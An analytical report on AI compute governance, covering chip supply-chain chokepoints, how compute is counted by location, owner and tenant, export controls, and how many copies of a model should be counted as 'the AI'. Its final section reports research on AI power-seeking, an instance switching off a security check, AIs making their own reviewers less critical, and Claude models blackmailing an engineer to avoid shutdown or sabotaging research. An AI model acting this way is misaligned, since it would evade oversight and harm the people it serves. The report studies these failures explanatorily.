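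A map of AI suppliers alone would miss the logic capacity that the four designers could take from other customers. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use much of the capacity outside the designers' 11 per cent. If the designers outbid those customers and doubled their share to 22 per cent, everyone else's supply would fall by about 12 per cent. They could not double their use of high-bandwidth memory in this way, because they already had nearly all of it. The logic capacity left to take from other customers will shrink as AI chips fill a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

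### The T-glass shortage

Epoch AI's three components do not include glass cloth, which has also held up production. T-glass has been scarce since the end of 2024, according to Wang and Wang's *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up*. AI chip packages are large and run hot, so the substrate could warp without a material, such as T-glass, that barely expands. TrendForce (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts Nittobo's share of the T-glass market at roughly 90 per cent.

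In November 2026, Li (2026) reported in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* that Nittobo would invest another 20 billion yen, about $127 million. The company plans to raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chip components cost $52 billion in 2025. Nittobo's new investment equals about a quarter of 1 per cent of that amount, so a map that ranked suppliers by revenue would put the company near the bottom.

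Demand is growing partly because packages are getting larger. Nvidia's interposers grew from 814 to 1,700 square millimetres between its Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. If the amount of cloth in each package doubled again by fiscal 2029, Nittobo's planned capacity would supply only 1.8 times as many packages as in fiscal 2025. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expects demand to exceed supply until the end of 2027. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful forecast, with no relief before mid-2027.

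How fragile the tier looks depends on what an analyst includes in it. Wang names Nittobo and Taiwan Glass as the two largest makers of high-end glass cloth, so that category has at least two major suppliers, while T-glass, a low-expansion cloth, has only one. A chip designer who needed low-expansion cloth would underestimate the supply risk by looking at the wider category, unless Taiwan Glass could make enough of that cloth.

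If all of Nittobo's T-glass factories stopped, a model that treats all T-glass makers as one unit would show supply falling to zero. A model that separates the firms would show about 10 per cent of supply remaining, or 15 per cent if the other makers could raise their output by half. The single-unit model is therefore nearly right for a sudden, complete stoppage at Nittobo.

It is less accurate for a partial loss, because AI companies are not the only buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage* reports that Apple sent representatives to Japan to seek supplies. Suppose AI chips used 60 per cent of the cloth and other products used 40, and output fell by 30 per cent. If AI companies outbid everyone else, they could still get all the cloth they needed, leaving other buyers with a quarter of their usual supply.

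There are more alternatives over a period of several years. New makers are entering the market and companies are developing substitute materials, according to 小島 (2026), *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. Solid glass substrates are moving closer to commercial use, according to Yu (2026), *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift*. These could replace the cloth-and-resin core, although many designs would probably still need Ajinomoto's film.

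Designers have to test a new material before they use it in an expensive package, so substitutes would be little help in the first weeks of a stoppage. A coarse map that omits substitutes is therefore much more misleading for a five-year plan than for an emergency.

The most serious omission could be the glass tier. A designer who buys substrates from both Ibiden and Unimicron may seem to have a backup. If both rely on Nittobo's cloth, a stoppage at Nittobo would affect both, but the designer would see this only on a map that extended two steps further up the supply chain. In *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion*, Counterpoint Research estimates a substrate shortage of about 20 per cent and expects no entirely new substrate plants before 2027, so neither substrate maker is likely to have much spare capacity.

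### Concentration as a lever

Supply planners worry about dependence on single firms, but this dependence also makes chips easier to regulate, as Sastry and colleagues argue. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced chips for other companies, and Samsung had the rest. New competitors cannot appear quickly. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

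Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes further and calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development later, even if they do not want to halt it now. During a halt, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, so they would have fewer places to watch if there were fewer factories. Barnett thinks keeping the supply chain concentrated would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

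Adding firms to a tier makes supply more reliable but control less reliable. Supply continues as long as some of the firms are working, but control can fail if a single firm refuses to cooperate. The table assumes that factories in the same tier are the same size and that each firm independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing.

| Tier | Supply lost if one factory fails | Chance that at least one firm refuses |
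|---|---|---|
| One firm with one factory | 100% | 10% |
| One firm with five factories | 20% | 10% |
| Five firms with one factory each | 20% | 41% |

A supply planner should count the factories that could fail, while a regulator should count the firms that could refuse to comply. One firm with five factories suits both, because four factories remain if one fails and the regulator needs only one firm to comply. However, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and a bankruptcy, strike or government order could stop all five factories at once.

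A tier with one firm is not always a good place for a regulator to intervene. Cutting off Nittobo's cloth would also affect phones, and Nittobo is so many steps from the finished chip that it may not know which chips its cloth ends up in. But Epoch AI notes that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely to AI. A limit on TSMC's advanced packaging would therefore be much more specific to AI than a limit on its logic chips.

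Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. American export controls blocked most of China's access to high-bandwidth memory. James reports that Ajinomoto has told customers in mainland China that it will cut their supply of film by 30 per cent. Chinese firms meet less than 5 per cent of the country's needs, and they are racing to get substitutes approved. If they succeed, foreign regulators will lose influence over that tier. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance, along with the concentration of power in whoever controls the supply.

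This is a problem for Barnett's proposal, which relies on export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated. The controls make it harder for an excluded country to build its own supply chain, but they also give it a stronger reason to try. Barnett has the better case for lithography, where a rival would need many years to catch up, but a weaker one for materials, where new makers are already appearing. Sastry and colleagues also mention a view that companies could make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, though much less efficiently. Treating the tier as a single unit with no substitute would therefore overstate how long a ban would work.

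Even a perfect chokepoint controls only new chips, and chips already in data centres would keep working. A chokepoint's usefulness also depends on which government has authority over the firm. ASML is in the Netherlands, TSMC is in Taiwan, and Nittobo and Ajinomoto are in Japan, so an American regulator would need the cooperation of at least one other government, or some way to pressure the firm.

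Supply planners and regulators could still both get much of what they want, because a regulator may need only one tier with few firms. Suppose five tiers each depend on a single firm, and each firm independently has a 5 per cent chance of a long stoppage in a given year. The chance of at least one stoppage is 23 per cent. If four of the tiers gained enough spare suppliers, the chance would fall to little more than 5 per cent, and every new chip would still depend on the single firm in the fifth tier.

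A second large maker of T-glass would therefore take away almost none of a regulator's leverage, while a second TSMC in a country that refused inspections would take away much of it. But if TSMC remained the only narrow tier, a large risk would also remain, because most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, where a blockade could stop exports from all of them at once.

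## Counting AI compute by country, owner and chip maker

An AI chip may be in a data centre in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a customer in a third. Analysts can therefore reach different conclusions about which country controls the world's AI compute, depending on whether they sort chips by location, owner, *operator* (the company that runs the machines), *tenant* (the customer that uses them) or chip designer.

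### One data centre, five counts

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, lists 185 government-backed AI projects. One of them, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

| Count by | Who | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates |
| Owner | Department of Government Enablement | United Arab Emirates |
| Operator | Oracle | United States |
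| Tenant | Government bodies and regulated industries | United Arab Emirates |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | United States |

Every chip would count as Emirati by location but American by operator. The owner is not entirely clear. The cloud relies on infrastructure from Core42, part of the Emirati company G42, so the department may not own the building.

### Countries by location, provider and designer

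Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, made three of these counts for nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the global market. Their unit is the *cloud region*, a cluster of large, connected data centres. They found 225 regions, of which 132 have AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The figures by provider come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, and those by chip designer come from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

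| Count by | United States | China | Europe | Countries with any of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 26 regions | 22 regions | 27 regions (EU only) | 33 |
| Cloud provider | 87 regions | 39 regions | 6 regions | The US, China and a handful in Europe |
| Chip designer | Over 95% of chips | Under 5% | No domestic supplier | 2 |

American companies must therefore run at least 61 regions outside the United States, and European companies run at most 6 of the 27 in the EU. Of the 33 countries that host AI chips, only 24 have hardware suited to training models. The other nine can only run trained models.

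By location, the EU looks slightly better supplied than the United States only because the census counts every region as one, whatever its size. The United States has 20 per cent of the regions in the census, yet almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The census also leaves out small local providers, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, so it probably understates how much compute domestic companies run.

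### The review of 775 data centres

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied a broader set of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", a term that in their prompt included partnerships with large companies. When Perplexity gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed all the data by hand and found projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion in existing and planned investment.

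| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involve AI, American companies' share of the value rises to 56 per cent.

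The biggest gap in the data is the last row, the projects whose operators are unidentified. American companies' share of the value would stay at 48 per cent if they ran none of these projects and rise to 84 per cent if they ran all of them. Many of the projects were still plans and may not have had an operator yet. The prompt may also have skewed the sample, since a search for "sovereign" projects could miss ordinary commercial data centres. China probably has more data centres than public sources show.

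Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure adds the American and Chinese shares, but all except 1 percentage point of the Chinese share is in China, where Chinese companies are not foreign. The foreign share is therefore closer to 49 per cent.

They also use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, which can be very misleading for a single project. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi cloud, or up to $885,000 for each of its 4,000 or so chips. The French AI company Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or about $60,000 a chip. The Abu Dhabi budget presumably covers much more than chips, and Mistral may have spent more than it borrowed, but a count by value would still make the site with fewer chips look about four times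 as large as the other.

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over. They take an estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 76 per cent figure measures possible legal claims, not control. Richardson and colleagues point out that control also depends on enforcement, existing international agreements and whether the company cooperates. An analyst who reads the figure as "America controls three-quarters of AI compute" treats the US government and its cloud companies as a single actor, and would miss cases where Oracle fought an order in court or the host country blocked it.

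### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a lower figure, about two-thirds.

These numbers are partly guesswork because few companies publish how many chips they have. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

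The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Google owns an enormous stock of chips, but Google DeepMind has to share them with the rest of the company. A race model that counted only the compute each lab owned would show OpenAI and Anthropic with almost none, and one that counted all of Google's chips as Google DeepMind's would exaggerate its lead.

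### Three threats

A foreign government can restrict a country's AI compute by banning sales of new chips or by ordering companies to stop running the chips already there. Suppose a country has 100 equal data centres on its own soil, all with American chips, and American companies operate 60 of them. The country looks self-sufficient if compute is counted by location, but completely dependent if it is counted by chip designer. If the United States ordered its operators to stop work, the country would lose 60 data centres at once, or fewer if it could seize some and keep them running. If the United States banned chip sales instead, the country would lose nothing at first, but its stock would shrink as chips wore out, and it would fall behind countries that could still buy new ones.

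Counting by location therefore hides how vulnerable a country's compute is to a supply cutoff, while counting by chip designer can exaggerate that vulnerability in the short run. Mistral's data centre is in France, and no American bank took part in the loan. A chip ban would not shut it down, but the site has only 44 megawatts of capacity, and Mistral wants 200 across Europe by the end of 2027. Under a ban, it would have to add the other 156 megawatts without Nvidia.

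Governments have started to worry about who operates data centres as well as where they are. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that now insist on full operational control and, in some cases, majority local ownership. American companies sell "sovereign" products to meet this demand, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence. CNAS likewise notes that national data centres can free a country from American cloud companies and still leave it reliant on American chips. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

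A cut-off can also come through a data centre's tenant. According to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide in June 2026. The models came back on 1 July. A hospital that relied on one of them would have lost access even if the model ran in a local data centre with a local owner.

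Location matters most for a domestic regulator's order, because a government's legal authority is clearest on its own territory. But the order has to go to someone who can carry it out, usually the operator. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records, check what AI companies say about their use of compute, and enforce rules against those companies. In Abu Dhabi, an order to stop a dangerous training run would probably go to Oracle, which might have conflicting instructions from Washington.

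A regulator that wants to restrain a particular lab also has to count compute by tenant, the company renting it. A lab that rents compute in six countries could move a training run between them. Its home government has authority over the company wherever the chips are, but host governments can act only against its operations within their borders. Operators could help with chips already in use, which controls at a supply-chain chokepoint cannot affect.

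For physical attacks, the useful count of compute is by location, because a missile damages whatever is at its target, whoever owns it. Countries and even cloud regions are too coarse as units, because ten data centres that share one substation may fail together, while ten on separate grids probably will not. Ownership still affects who might respond. An attack on the Abu Dhabi cloud would damage a site that an American company runs, which could deter one attacker and attract another.

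### Export controls by country and by firm

American export controls have used several of these counts at once. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in between, each with a basic cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

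Under the rule, whether chips counted towards a country's cap also depended on who bought them. An approved American cloud company could build data centres in middle-tier countries without using up their caps, as long as it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. If such a company had imported 4,000 chips for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, they would not have counted towards the cap for the Emirates, a middle-tier country. The same chips would have counted if a local company had bought them under an ordinary licence.

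Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap either. This exemption did poorly on the splitting test, because someone who secretly controlled 30 companies could have bought about 51,000 chips in a year, more than a whole country's basic allowance. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

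A narrower rule followed in January 2026. It covered exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but not the more powerful Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department would now decide licence applications for the covered chips case by case, rather than presume refusal. An exporter had to show, among other things, that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips and that the buyer would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers.

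| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Case-by-case rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | Nearly all | China and Macau |
| Main unit | The country, with exceptions for approved firms | The individual sale |
| Limit on quantity | A cap for each middle-tier country | Half of American sales of the same chip |
| Checks on the buyer | Strictest for firms that wanted exemption from the caps | Required for every licence |

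The second rule did not replace the first, since it did not cover how many chips Indonesia or the Emirates could buy. It did make the decision about China depend less on the country and more on the firm. The order against Anthropic was even more specific, because it applied to two models from one company.

### Smuggling and rental

A country-level rule fails when chips are not in the country listed on their paperwork. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going, so a count based on those documents would have put the chips in the wrong country.

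Overseas rental is harder to deal with because a count can miss the user even when everyone reports truthfully. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought. The arrangement appeared to be legal. Counts by location or owner would assign the chips to Indonesia, and only a count by tenant would connect them to China.

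Richardson and colleagues recorded who operates each data centre but not which customers rent its machines, so their data would also miss this case. A rule that checked only the buyer's nationality would miss it too.

A rule that covers tenants would close much of this gap, but investigators would have to check each tenant. Suppose there are 500 data centre operators abroad with 20 large tenants each, and an investigator needs ten working days a year to establish who really controls each tenant. The checks would take 100,000 working days a year, which would require about 455 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $91 million a year, nearly half of the roughly $191 million available to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in 2025. A country-level rule requires far fewer decisions, because officials can classify fewer than 200 countries once and revise the list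 occasionally.

The government could pass most of this cost to operators by requiring them to identify their own customers. Starting with the five American companies that own 71 per cent of AI compute would cost much less, and they already answer to American law, but they do not include Indosat. A customer who wanted to avoid the checks would try to rent from the owners of the remaining 29 per cent, where ownership is more scattered and American authority is weaker. A rule covering only the five companies would therefore miss many of the cases that justify having one.

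## "The AI" as one agent, many copies or many characters

A company may run thousands of copies of one model. These copies can fail separately, or they can fail together without sharing a plan. People discussing misalignment often call them all "the AI", as if they had one set of goals and could carry out one plan.

### The single-agent argument

In its simplest form, the argument has four steps. Someone builds an AI system that plans better than people do. The system has a stable goal that its developers did not intend. It pursues this goal in every situation and seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. People try to stop it and fail.

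Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think current training methods would give a superintelligent AI preferences nobody chose, and that people would lose a conflict with it. They illustrate this with a story about a single AI, Sable, whose many copies work towards the same ends.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a more cautious version of the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

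1. Developers become able to build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
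5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires a single AI. Carlsmith allows a capable system to consist of many smaller ones and to have goals that change with circumstances. The harm in premises 4 and 5 is a total across systems. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have little power compared with people, even though no single person or institution rules the world.

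| Step in the simple argument | Does the AI have to be one actor? |
|---|---|
| A system plans better than people do | No, it can have many parts |
| Its goals are unintended | No, different systems can have different unintended goals |
| It pursues them in every situation | Yes, if the plan depends on work in several separate conversations |
| It defeats human resistance | Yes, if success requires coordination, but not if separate systems do enough harm between them |

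Carlsmith suggests that copies of a misaligned system may coordinate and share information much better than groups of people can. But being identical does not give copies a reason to cooperate. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies work against each other. Copies would have a reason to cooperate if they all wanted the same outcome in the world, such as the survival of their model, but not if each wanted only to finish its own task.

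Carlsmith's definition of a planner also includes systems that have goals only while working on a task. An instance of such a system might seize extra computing power to finish its work but would have no reason to save any for the next instance.

### Weights, instances, characters and teams

"The AI" can refer to at least four things. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An *instance* is one running copy of the model. A *character* is a person-like figure the model plays, with a fairly stable way of behaving, such as the assistant Claude or a villain in a story. A *team* is several instances working on a common task.

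| Unit | What holds it together | What can divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same trained numbers in every copy | Copies get different instructions and information |
| Instance | One conversation or task and its memory | Little, but it usually ends with the task |
| Character | A stable way of behaving | The same model can play other characters |
| Team | Messages, shared files and a common task | Members can have different instructions or even different models |

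In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that let people discuss what an AI seems to want without deciding whether it has a mind.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that trying to locate this entity physically leads to a dead end. A risk modeller can ask the more practical question of what could carry a plan from one day to the next. Chalmers's answer works well for that question because a new conversation normally starts without memory of the last one, so a long plan needs either a long conversation or notes that later instances can read.

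Characters are more controversial. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the possibility that characters have minds. They describe the opposing view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks users only imagine a character's mind, partly because several models may help to produce a character in a single conversation.

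A forecaster does not need to settle this, because a character can be a useful unit if it helps predict behaviour. But Birch's observation affects how to count AIs, because one model can play many characters and several models can play the same one, so the number of characters may differ from the number of models.

### One bad act among 1,000 instances

Suppose a company uses 1,000 instances of one model to run its software, and one of them switches off a security check to finish its task. Whether the company has one faulty instance or a thousand depends on why that instance did so.

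| Cause | Which other instances might do the same? | Unit to fix |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky random choice | Any of them, but rarely and at different times | The single action |
| A misleading message in the task | Those that read the message | The message |
| An instruction to finish at any cost | Those with the same instruction | The team or character |
| A tendency that the model learned in training | All of them, whenever a similar situation arises | The weights |

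Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so engineers can rerun the task to see how much of the result was due to chance. If the instance switches off the check in 1 run out of 30, chance played a large part. If it does so in 29, something about the model or the task makes it respond that way. The engineers can then change the message, the instructions and the character's name one at a time. If the problem persists through all these changes but disappears when they use another model, the weights are probably the cause.

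*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic investigate unwanted behaviour by its models. Their conclusions often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation influenced it.

A shared fault can also be harder to find in a trial. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching off its check on a given day. If the instances fail independently, a 30-day trial will almost certainly reveal the problem. If they all fail in response to a message that arrives on one day in 1,000, the trial has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it, and the company loses all 1,000 checks on the day the message arrives.

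These copies fail together without cooperating, but an attack that required cooperation would be harder. Suppose it has 20 steps, each carried out by a different instance, and each instance has a 50 per cent chance of taking part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 take part is about 1 in a million, and a model that treats the AI as one agent with a 50 per cent chance of attacking would greatly overstate the risk. But copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same request, so the true figure could be much closer to 50 per cent than to 1 in a million.

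A company that runs 1,000 AI instances and assumes they are independent may restart the one that failed and leave the same fault in the other 999. If it assumes they are one agent, it may shut them all down because of one random error. Leaving the fault in place is usually the more dangerous mistake if a failure could be irreversible, but a shutdown could be worse in a hospital that depends on the software.

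Using more instances as reviewers may not make the review much more independent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when AIs launch their own reviewers, they sometimes instruct them in ways that make the reviews much less critical.

### Are a model's errors consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to study whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They normally collected at least 30 responses to each question and split the error into two parts:

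error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far a model's average response is from the correct one. *Variance* measures how much its responses differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

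In coding tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a particular test with probability q, the formulas become

error = 1 − q

bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q(1 − q)

Dividing variance by error gives an incoherence of q, the model's pass rate. Incoherence is 0 on a test the model always fails and 0.9 on one it fails a tenth of the time.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

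Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts of different lengths at the same task. On both science questions and software problems, the longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent, so task difficulty alone does not explain the incoherence.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

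Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against assuming that every model already behaves like a single determined agent, but using it to forecast a takeover has several problems.

Incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although total error falls by more than half. High incoherence also does not rule out a stable goal. An AI that deliberately sabotaged a random tenth of its coding jobs would score 90 per cent on the tests it sabotaged, the same as one that failed them by accident at the same rate.

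The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched those targets reasonably well. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias could dominate as the model becomes more capable. The study is therefore weak evidence about an AI that has learned the wrong goal very well. The models tested also date from 2025, and later ones are much more capable.

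The choice of unit also matters because combining many responses makes errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

A shared influence that hardly matters to any one firm can dominate an industry's total, and a shared bias can do the same across a company's 1,000 AI instances. Suppose each instance handles one purchase and favours the same supplier by an average of $1, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of $3. Variance makes up 90 per cent of the squared error for one instance, which looks like a hot mess, but less than 1 per cent of the squared error for the total of all 1,000 purchases.

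Incoherence lowers the risk from a long plan more than the risk from a small bias that many copies repeat. An instance with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan will complete the whole plan only 36 per cent of the time. It may correct some mistakes, but, as Hägele and colleagues point out, actions in the real world are often irreversible.

### Does training carry over to new situations?

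The single-agent argument assumes that an AI's goals stay the same when its situation changes. Developers who want safe AI similarly need good behaviour to carry over from one situation to another. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the aim as preventing an AI from going rogue even in situations where it could succeed. Testing an AI in such a situation would be dangerous, so developers have to rely partly on how it behaves elsewhere.

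Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to behave safely mostly through ordinary chat, in which the models did not use software tools. When researchers put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could take actions, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. An assessor who treated Claude as the same unit in both settings could have seen good behaviour in chat and missed the blackmail.

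In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to fix the problem. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of dilemmas that involved blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas only reduced this to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 per cent.

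A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced a similar improvement with only one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

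Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the weights were the same. They think the model partly stopped playing the character Anthropic had trained and fell back on AI characters from its earlier training, many of them from science fiction. In this test, the character was a better guide to behaviour than the weights alone, though an imperfect one, because the model also misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude.

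Kutasov and colleagues taught a model about its character by training it on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on first.

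Lindsey is less optimistic, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which show that some training can generalise broadly. Those experiments also used older models, so the same methods may not work as well on newer ones.

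If training usually has narrow effects, developers should be less confident that a model's good behaviour will extend to situations they have not tested. A bad goal would also be less likely to control everything the model does. One set of weights could then be safe as a customer service assistant but dangerous as a programmer, without a single hidden goal explaining both.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

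Copies of one model share every flaw in its weights, although chance and different instructions may keep them from all failing at once. A company running 1,000 copies might therefore replace half of them with another developer's model. This would help against a flaw that only one of the models had, but the two models might make many of the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

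| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than expected.

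Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. The gap doesn't measure shared mistakes alone, because firms that ranked applicants well would also reject some of the same unsuitable people.

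*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found similar agreement among 37 models on a test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no question that all 37 got wrong, even if each model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the models learned from much of the same internet text, training on human feedback gave them similar habits, and they have similar designs. Some of the answers may also have been in their training data.

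These correlations could arise even if the models shared no flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Unpredictable events therefore raise the correlation even between very different models.

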